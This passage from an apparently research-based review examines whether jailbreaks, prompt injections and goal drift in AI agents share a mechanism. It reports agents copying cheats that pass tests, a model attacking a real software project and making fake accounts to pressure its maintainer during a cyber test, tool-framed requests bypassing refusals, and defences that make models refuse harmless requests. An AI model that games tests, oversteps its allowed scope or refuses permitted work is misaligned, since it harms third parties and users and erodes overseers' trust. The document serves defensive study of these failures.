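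Vaid changed the label to separate these explanations. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected or left it unlabelled, which suggests that they treat acceptance partly as permission. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line explaining that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied the cheat, so permission can't be the whole explanation. The example also showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not.

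Some agents cheated without seeing an example. When their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 did. The instructions banned the cheat but suggested that a passing score was what mattered, and the agents may have favoured the score. This resembles a conflict between two parts of the assigned goal more than a loss of the goal.

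Vaid also looked for an internal signal of permission in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe scored 0 for an agent working alone and 1 for an agent told that cheating was allowed. The score was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without a label. But the confidence intervals overlap considerably, and Vaid did not edit the internal state to test whether the signal caused cheating.

Much of the effect lasted only while the record remained available. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This fits context conditioning, but agents copied a cheat more often when it was presented as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than when it was presented as their own earlier attempt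 (72 of 84).

In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and submissions carried no labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so cheating can spread widely without lasting changes in the agents' behaviour.

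Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may reflect its training, but the ranking of models seems to depend on the setting. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. As in the fund, a model can appear very resistant until researchers change the record or the task.

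### Harm in pursuit of the assigned task

An agent can also do serious harm while keeping its goal. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In ten runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI recorded.

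In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and no real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models had not been told to avoid the internet.

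This incident wasn't a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a case of goal drift. No user talked the model out of a refusal, and nobody planted instructions to attack the project. The model didn't drift from its goal either, because it kept trying to complete the task. Making the agent more committed to its goal would not have helped and might have made matters worse.

The case still partly resembles a jailbreak. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

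Zhao and colleagues found a comparable gap in chat models, which sometimes represented a request as harmful and complied anyway. But an answer to a direct question doesn't show what the model represented during the attack, because the question may have prompted a judgement the model had not made while pursuing the data. To establish a common mechanism, researchers would need to measure how strongly the model represents harm just before the harmful action and test whether strengthening that representation stops the attack.

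### Whether goal drift is one mechanism

"Goal drift" probably covers several mechanisms. If a bad summary leaves out a rule, restoring the rule fixes the problem, but an agent that has inherited drift already has the rule and still copies the earlier behaviour in its record. In the coding experiments, whether the same kind of pressure gets an agent to break a rule can depend on which value the rule protects. Of these, inherited drift seems the most likely to share a mechanism with jailbreaks, because many-shot jailbreaks also depend on examples of earlier behaviour.

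In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) proposes a further division. In commitment drift, the goal is absent from the agent's later inputs, so the charity's assistant might forget about emissions altogether. In binding drift, the goal is present but the agent loses track of what it refers to, so the assistant might remember emissions but mistake the dirtiest courier for the cleanest.

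Arjmandi tested the idea with an agent playing puzzle games, using ordinary software to store the agent's plan and link its goals to objects in the game. Switching off plan storage raised the measured rate of abandonment from zero to 100%. Switching off the links changed neither kind of drift, apparently because other software already prevented the agent from acting on the wrong object. The experiment therefore demonstrated only the half of the proposal about commitment.

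Even that half is weak evidence. The main test used one game and three random seeds, and the abandonment rate could be calculated for only two of the runs without a stored plan. In those runs, the software worked out the plan that the full system would have made but never showed it to the agent, so the agent's departures from it are unsurprising. No version of the agent completed a level in 52 valid runs, so the experiment also can't show whether keeping to the plan would have helped.

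*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes three things that can be confused when discussing long tasks: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can process at once, and the information a system keeps between steps. An agent may fail a long task even though the whole record fits into its input, as Qwen did after the system prompt changed, or fail a fairly short one because a summary left out one sentence.

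Failures over very long runs are harder to classify. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models sometimes fail catastrophically over extended runs. Researchers can't tell from the failure alone whether, for example, the agent forgot an instruction, kept repeating a mistake or simply managed the business poorly.

In any behavioural test of goals, a lack of ability can look like a weak commitment to the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way to a goal square in simple mazes. It made more wrong moves as the mazes became larger and more complicated, though nothing suggests that it had stopped trying to reach the square. Judged by wrong moves alone, it would seem less committed to the goal in the harder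 mazes.

The same agent also did something that the explanations so far don't explain well. When the maze contained a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The key had no use, and no message encouraged the agent to collect it. The cooking assistant that buys a frying pan because the recipe mentions one makes a similar mistake. An agent can apparently pursue an object that often matters in similar tasks even when there is no attacker, conflict of values or missing instruction.

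## Tests that carry an attack or a refusal into another setting

A transfer test keeps one thing the same, changes another, and checks whether the result holds. Researchers have compared how a model handles the same request when it answers in words and when it acts through tools. They have also tried one probe on several kinds of jailbreak, and one attack on several models. Only tests that carry something from one type of failure to another provide direct evidence on whether the failures share a mechanism, and such tests are rare.

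### Refusing in chat and acting through tools

Suppose a staff member asks the charity's assistant for a donor's private records. The assistant might refuse in chat but look up the records when it has a database tool. If one refusal mechanism covered harmful requests in general, the assistant should refuse in both settings.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three matched versions: plain chat, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. The harmful requests formed 384 of these triples. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or skipped a required approval. The main measure was

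divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made unsafe calls for 150 of those 289 (52%).

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools | Divergence with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
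| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |

Across these five models, refusing more in chat was almost unrelated to diverging less, with a rank correlation of −0.1. System prompts with explicit safety reminders reduced divergence in every model, but Qwen's was still 39%.

A low divergence can also mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of tool calls for harmful requests were unsafe.

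The versions with tools also worded the request differently and usually named a tool, so the wording may explain part of the gap. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* reports a similar gap in 1,040 pairs of prompts with matching harmful intent. Expressing the request as tool operations reduced refusals from 85% to 45% in GPT-OSS-20b and from 81% to 70% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often complied with requests involving fraud or discrimination but refused most requests for hate speech, where the harm is in the words themselves. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation, since safety training done mostly on chat may not cover a harmful act made up of ordinary-looking tool calls.

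In an earlier study, *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for a refusal and a forbidden tool call in the same run. They tested six models in 17,420 runs, most of them jailbreak attempts. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the text that followed the last tool call. A model could therefore have fetched records, seen what they contained and then declined to share them. Such a late refusal would not show that the model's words and actions come from separate decisions. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem because their refusals and tool calls come from separate runs.

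Tool avoidance affects these results too. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of jailbreak runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Claude often recognised the attack before giving in to it. A keyword search of its reasoning found that it had acknowledged the risk in 222 of 254 unsafe runs. In a separate run, where software blocked forbidden calls, it identified the jailbreak, decided not to help, and then requested four secret credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. Dong and colleagues similarly found that agents noticed a prompt injection and still failed to defend themselves. The keyword search is a rough method, though, and agents that recognise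 a jailbreak could fail to resist it for different reasons than agents that recognise a prompt injection.

### Restoring the refusal signal

To find out why refusals fail to carry over, Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from harmful and harmless chat prompts. Activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and showed no clear change in the fifth, Llama. Lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

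They then used activation patching to restore the signal. For each harmful prompt with tools, they set the state's position along the direction to its value on the matching chat prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe calls that this prevented. The last two columns don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Model made a safe call instead | Model made no call |
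|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

The edit mostly stopped the models from acting and rarely made their actions safer. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Gemma's figure of 90% is less impressive than it looks, because Gemma made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts before the edit and almost all of the improvement came from making no call.

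As in the clamp example, much of the apparent safety from steering came from lost ability. In Mistral and Llama, an edit strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of tool calls on harmless requests. In Mistral, a weaker edit reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts and left harmless tool use unchanged.

The choice of refusal direction may partly explain the small effects of patching. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' experiments. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, removing it reduced refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but raised them from 78% to 94% in Qwen. It also reduced Qwen's unsafe tool calls from 46% to 24%, although they should have increased if the direction restrains harmful actions. Gupta and colleagues had chosen the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differed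 most, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose the direction that best controlled refusal. Only Command R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check that removing it barely changes the model's predictions on harmless prompts. A better direction might have prevented more unsafe calls, so the small effects are not strong evidence that refusal matters little for tool use.

Tools may also change refusal differently in different models. When Gupta and colleagues recomputed the refusal direction from prompts with tools, its cosine similarity to the chat direction was 0.74 to 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. In those models, tools seem to weaken the refusal signal without changing it much otherwise. In Command R and Llama, the similarity was only 0.39 and 0.21, so a refusal direction found in chat may not predict well how those models behave with tools.

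The user made all of these harmful requests, so the experiments compare jailbreaks in chat with similar failures in agents. They did not test instructions planted in tool results. If refusal carries over this poorly when the request stays nearly the same, it is unlikely to be a component shared with failures in which nobody makes a harmful request.

### Probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks

Another kind of transfer test keeps the probe fixed and changes the attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods. They trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On new prompts that used methods from the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three of five models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

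Kirch and colleagues then tested the probes on each of the ten most successful methods after leaving that method out of the training data. Accuracy was typically below 70% on average and often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which Kirch and colleagues say had no safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts and have no universal mechanism.

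The probes may have failed simply because they learned to recognise which method a prompt used. In the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%, so a probe could predict success fairly well from the method alone. That would not help with an unfamiliar method, even if every successful jailbreak had the same effect later in the model. Comparing successful and failed attempts that use the same method would help rule this out.

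The editing results give more support to a common component. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to guide edits to the models' internal states, then gave the edited models 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. Pushing the states towards predicted jailbreak success nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing the other way reduced it about as much as extra safety training. Something the probes learned from jailbreaks therefore also affected responses to plain requests. Non-linear probes, which can detect more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, guided these edits better than linear ones.

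Yu and colleagues found the reverse for injections, where probes worked across sources but the edits did not. A probe can fail to transfer even when an edit based on it is broadly useful, and vice versa, so testing one does not replace testing the other.

### Attacks that work on several models

Many attacks also work on models other than the one they were designed for. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal states in each model, then compared the lists:

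similarity = (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on either list)

If 50 of the 100 neighbours are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. The published measure pools the lists for all the prompts.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength against one was always a good predictor of whether it would succeed against the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

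Angell and colleagues then made some models more similar by training a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tested, jailbreaks that were strong against the student then succeeded more often against the teacher. The teacher had not changed, and the student had seen none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. A model's weakness to jailbreaks is therefore partly tied to how it represents ordinary text.

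Whether attacks transfer between models is weak evidence about whether different failures share a mechanism. If jailbreaks depended on one component and injections on an unrelated one, but every model learned both components from similar text, both kinds of attack would transfer well between models. Conversely, a single component might cause both failures in every model but take a different form in each. Attacks would then rarely transfer between models, even though the shared-mechanism hypothesis was true.

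Injections transfer between models too. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their injection contest on all 13 models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked against Opus. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the same pattern would appear if attacks simply varied in strength and models in resistance, because an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model would usually beat the others, whatever the mechanism.

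Even within prompt injection, the most effective strategies depended on the agent's job. Dziemian and colleagues ranked the three best strategies for each kind of agent (those that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen), and only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Still, nearly identical versions of one template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### The same injection at a later step

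Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied how far into a task an agent would meet a planted instruction. GPT-4o-mini worked on 20 tasks, each designed around a sequence of three tools. Rashidi put the instruction in the result of the first tool call, then the second, and so on up to a fifth call that the tasks didn't require.

| Step with the planted instruction | Successful attacks in 20 runs | Runs that reached the step | Success rate in those runs |
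|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 29% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The overall success rate fell from 60% at the first step to 10% at the third and zero after that, mostly because the agent finished before it reached the instruction. Among runs that did reach it, the rate still fell, from 12 of 18 to 2 of 7, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18).

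A real decline would fit the continuation account, because an agent that has taken a few steps towards the user's goal has a pattern to continue. Arike and colleagues' agents similarly resisted pressure better when their earlier steps matched their goal. But Rashidi also changed which tool carried the instruction, and we can't infer much from three steps about an agent that has worked for weeks.

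Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted instruction at any step. At the first step, it used no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the instruction. It used a tool in the other 11 and did not follow the instruction in any of them. A low attack rate can therefore reflect both resistance to the attack and a tendency not to use tools, as in the experiments on harmful requests.

### Comparing the failures directly

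Some tricks work in both jailbreaks and injections. Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's reasoning does. Such text also had the highest success rate, by a narrow margin, of the 27 strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that imitations of a system message got every model in an earlier contest to break its rules. That contest included both attacks by users and attacks planted in outside data. These results fit the role confusion account, at least for attacks that disguise where text comes from.

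Telling a model that it is in a new mode, a common trick in persona jailbreaks, may also help injections. In Rashidi's first-step test, a planted instruction that used this trick succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, while a plainly worded one succeeded in 5 of 20. Rashidi reports no significant differences, but compared each style only with a third one that claimed authority. Comparing the new-mode and plain wordings directly gives p ≈ 0.004, or about 0.02 after correcting for the six possible comparisons between the four styles tested. The new-mode wording may have worked because it sounded more like a genuine instruction, so this result doesn't show that the agent's internal persona changed.

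If jailbreaks and injections share a cause, models that resist one should tend to resist the other, even after accounting for capability and developer. The earlier contest included 22 models and 1.8 million attempts. Attacks through the user's messages succeeded 5.7% of the time, and attacks through outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time. For prohibited content, the category closest to an ordinary jailbreak, the rates were 4.8% and 15.9%. Attacks through outside data worked better in these scenarios, but these averages don't show whether the same models were weak against both. The contest's main ranking of models combined the two types of attack, and Dziemian and colleagues' contest covered only injections.

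Chat scores alone can't measure how vulnerable an agent is to attack. About half of the attacks in Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues' *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) are specific to agents, and about two in five either carry over from the underlying model or become stronger in an agent.

Neither contest measured goal drift. Two of the models in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were also tested in Menon and colleagues' drift experiments. Both were among the models most resistant to planted instructions, but only GPT-5.1 consistently kept its goals. Sonnet also made far fewer forbidden calls than the other models in Cartagena and Teixeira's jailbreak tests, though mostly because it avoided using tools. So a model can do well against both planted instructions and jailbreaks and still drift, but two models are too few to estimate how strongly these failures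 are correlated.

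## Training experiments: does a fix for one failure help the others?

Training a model against one failure and then measuring the others tests for a shared cause more directly than comparing finished models does. The result is misleading if the model has only become more cautious, or if the training data already contained examples of the other failures.

### The first hierarchy training

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a system prompt share one underlying mechanism. In their view, models had no ranking of instructions and often gave a stranger's text the same priority as a developer's. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions when these were compatible with higher-ranked ones. When the two conflicted, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked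 instruction, or to refuse if that was impossible.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, yet the trained model resisted them over 30% better than a model that had the same general training without the hierarchy examples. This is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it appears, because an appendix explains that the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system message, the highest-ranked role. A model that ranked its sources perfectly should have been more likely to obey them there. The training may instead have taught the model to distrust text that resembles an attack. The trained model also did worse on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, which fits this explanation.

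Researchers have since tried finer rankings, such as the five levels in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). OpenAI's IH-Challenge focused on tasks that a model can't pass by taking shortcuts.

### Training on simple rules

Each IH-Challenge task has a rule from a high-ranking role, a slot for a message from a lower-ranking role, and a short program that checks whether the reply kept the rule. The rules are simple requirements, such as replying in a set format, including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. Some tasks combine up to six rules, and others require the model to pick out a detail, such as the last city mentioned, and print it in a fixed form. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect how the model handled conflicting instructions and not a lack of skill. They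 also included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure.

An attacker model filled the gaps by writing a message, trying it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, the model in training, checking whether the reply broke the rule, and revising the message within a fixed number of attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded GPT-5-Mini for replies that followed the rule. The attacker model never changed, but its attacks became harder because they had to work against a model that kept improving. Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out because a short program can't judge them objectively.

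Robustness here means the share of conflicts in which the reply satisfies the higher-ranked instruction. Across 16 benchmarks, training raised the average from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success and the chance to refine their attacks. Robustness against them rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, even though they made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. But the model had trained on the same kinds of task, so this result shows resistance to new attacks more than transfer to new situations.

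The other tests were further from the training tasks.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Injections in OpenAI's internal test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injections and other conflicts) | 88% | 91% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
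| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The rise from 44% to 100% needed no change to the system prompt. In the sample tasks that Guo and colleagues published, the attack is in a user's message, whereas the internal test planted instructions in agents' tool results. If the rest of the training data was similar, the model learned something about the rank of instructions that carried over from user messages to tool results. This would be good evidence that user attacks on system rules and indirect injections share a cause. But the internal test used a fixed set of attacks, and the gain on the public benchmark was only three percentage points. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished model on the original kinds of task, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed.

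Training made the model's ordinary chat slightly worse, as the last two rows show. Without harmless requests in the training data, it could also have made the model too cautious. When Guo and colleagues removed those requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, and the safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations fell from 77% to 61%.

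### A policy in the system prompt

Guo and colleagues also report that unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's set of difficult safety conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with no loss of helpfulness. The training contained no jailbreaks, so this seems to be the result required to support the shared-mechanism hypothesis. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), attributes failures involving forbidden requests, leaks of private information and prompt injections to "the same root cause": the model may follow the wrong instruction.

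However, the trained model achieved this result with a safety policy in its system prompt. Suppose a staff member asks the charity's assistant for a phishing email. If the system prompt forbids phishing, the request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, which is the kind of conflict the model trained on. If the system prompt doesn't mention phishing, the limit comes only from the model's safety training. The request then conflicts with no instruction in the text, so the hierarchy gives the model no reason to refuse.

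The policy therefore turns a jailbreak into a hierarchy conflict. Guo and colleagues accurately describe the result as an improvement in how well developers can steer a model's safety through its system prompt. They found a similar improvement when they used one general policy instead of a separate policy for each type of harm. But they report no safety gain for the trained model without a policy, so their results don't show that hierarchy training strengthens the limits a model has already learned.

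The root cause OpenAI gives is also too broad to identify a mechanism. A model that follows the wrong instruction may have misjudged its source, judged the source correctly but ignored its rank, or failed to recognise a harmful request. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) offers a similarly broad description of jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as cases where changing how a request is presented changes an answer that should stay the same. Its jailbreak training paired 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions, so it tested whether the method works on jailbreaks, not whether fixing sycophancy would also fix jailbreaks.

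### The same test without a policy

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, measured jailbreaks both with and without a safety policy. They trained small open models on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts, about half of which conflicted. A judge model gave each answer one score for following the system prompt and another for serving the user. The training maximised the user score, on the condition that the average system score stayed above a threshold τ, which they set at 0.7. A weight λ controlled how much the system score counted, and the training adjusted it after each batch:

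new λ = max(0, λ − η · (average system score − τ))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.5 and a batch averages 0.5 on the system score, λ rises by 0.1, and the next update puts more emphasis on the system prompt. When the average is above 0.7, λ falls and the user's request counts for relatively more. In Qwen3-1.7B, this method raised the average system score on conflicting prompts from 0.56 to 0.70 and the user score from 0.26 to 0.47.

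The table shows how often the same model gave harmful answers.

| Test | Original, no policy | HIPO, no policy | Original, policy | HIPO, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, a jailbreak collection | 48.5% | 42.3% | 30.6% | 22.6% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 35.8% | 25.4% | 27.3% | 19.4% |
| Plain harmful requests | 16.3% | 13.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

Harmful answers fell by 13% to 29% in relative terms without a policy and by 26% to 34% with one. So some of the benefit carried over to limits that the model had learned only in training. But on WildJailbreak, adding the policy to the original model helped about three times as much as HIPO did without a policy. The model refused harmless requests about as often as before, so general caution probably doesn't explain the gains. However, these results come from one very small model, and the training may have improved its ability to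 follow rules of any kind.

The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same collection depended on whether the model had a policy. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers to plain harmful requests from 16% to 22% without a policy, but lowered it from 10% to 5% with one. Testing only with the policy would therefore have hidden the fact that the training weakened the model's own limits. With the policy, the fine-tuned model also refused 28% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the original.

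HIPO also raised the share of attention the model gave to the system prompt just before replying, from 82.2% to 82.7%. The researchers describe this shift as the mechanism behind HIPO's success, though they acknowledge that attention weights aren't strict proof of a cause. Loss of attention to the system prompt is also a possible cause of goal drift, but the shift here is tiny, and the main experiments didn't test injections or long agent tasks.

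### Training only against injections

Other researchers have trained models specifically to ignore instructions in outside data. An early method, StruQ, shows the model a task with a planted instruction in the data and trains it to give the answer to the original task. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the answer that the attacker wanted as an example of what to avoid:

loss = −log σ(β · (change in log-probability of the right answer − change in log-probability of the attacker's answer))

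The changes are relative to the model before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely and the attacker's answer less likely.

SecAlign used only simple planted instructions in training, but it also protected against more sophisticated ones. An attack that searches for effective wording succeeded more than half the time against StruQ, while the strongest attack tested on a Llama 3 model with SecAlign succeeded 8% of the time. Both methods also protected agents in InjecAgent, a test that uses tool results containing planted instructions. Attack success fell from 75.9% to 2.2% with StruQ and to zero with SecAlign, but InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the model can still do its normal work.

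The follow-up *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was a serious omission. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with the planted instructions always at the end of the data, as in SecAlign. In AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, attack success fell from 14.7% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 15.5%. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which was often the user's request, and sometimes it produced no output at all. When the researchers put about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead, attack success was only 1.9% and the model completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks.

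A model can therefore reach an attack rate of zero by learning a rule about position that is unrelated to who is speaking. The version with varied positions is better evidence that training can improve how a model treats outside text, because the training examples weren't agent tasks. But the researchers didn't use role probes to check whether the model had become better at representing where text came from.

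None of these experiments measures transfer to jailbreaks. The SecAlign paper states that its method cannot defend against them, because failing to rank instructions and failing to reject harmful content are different vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the paper reports no jailbreak test of the trained models. Meta-SecAlign excludes attacks by users. The weights of two of its trained models are public, however, so others could easily compare their jailbreak rates with those of the original models. Unchanged rates would be some of the clearest evidence yet against a common cause.

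The SecAlign researchers tried to adapt a jailbreak method to injection. They filled the data with examples of a model obeying planted instructions, much as many-shot jailbreaking uses examples of harmful answers. This did not make injections more successful, even against the undefended Llama 3 model. The result is weak evidence against continuation as a cause of injection, although it covers only one model and one simple planted command. The researchers suspect that obeying an injection is harder to teach through examples than answering a harmful question.

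### Building the separation into the model

Developers can train a model to recognize untrusted text by changing the tokens' initial vectors as well as adding tags. One approach, which Guo and colleagues mention, learns a vector for each role and adds it to the initial vector of every token in that role. ASIDE, a design Zverev and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead rotates the initial vectors of all data tokens, so the same word enters the model in a different form depending on whether it is an instruction or data. Its reported gains were on injection benchmarks and appeared without any training on attacks.

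These designs could be a good test of role confusion. An attacker can imitate a user's style inside an email but can't change how the software encodes the email's tokens. If the model then represents sources more accurately, injections should succeed less often. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning inside a user's message should also weaken, if the design gives reasoning its own encoding. Plainly worded harmful requests from a real user should succeed as often as before. This pattern would be evidence that injections share a cause with jailbreaks that rely on impersonation, but not with jailbreaks in general.

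### Training backup refusal directions

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six different jailbreaks all reduced activation along the usual refusal direction, by up to 83%, in the models they studied. Removing that one direction was enough to make the models comply, so Coalson and Hong trained models to have backup refusal directions.

The method first finds a direction that controls refusal. It then removes that direction at every layer while the model processes harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Next it finds another direction, removes both, and trains again, for ten rounds. The removal is a version of the formula that Arditi and colleagues used, extended to several directions:

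h' = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the refusal directions found so far. On harmless requests, the method removes nothing and trains the model to keep answering as it did originally.

The training used plain harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts, but it also protected against jailbreaks. Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers only from zero to 1%. When the training removed only the newest direction each time, the final rate of harmful answers was 97%, so that model hadn't learned true backups.

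The jailbreaks weakened the new directions unevenly. Two of them reduced activation along the first two directions by more than half but affected the next three less. This fits a component with several parts that different jailbreaks disable to different degrees. The last five directions were barely active on any harmful request, so the model may also have learned ways to refuse that a single direction can't describe.

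Some models also became more cautious. After training, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests they answered fell from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% for Gemma 2 9B. It fell only from 98% to 92% for Llama 3 8B, whose average attack success rate dropped from 10.9% to 0.5%, so the improvement doesn't depend on widespread refusal.

Coalson and Hong's main experiments did not include injections, agents or goal drift. Their method would probably do little to stop the charity's assistant from forwarding invoices to a stranger, because it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and forwarding invoices is normally harmless. If it did make such injections succeed less often, without also reducing how much ordinary work the assistant completes, refusal would be a much better candidate for a shared component than the other evidence suggests.

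### The missing test of goal drift

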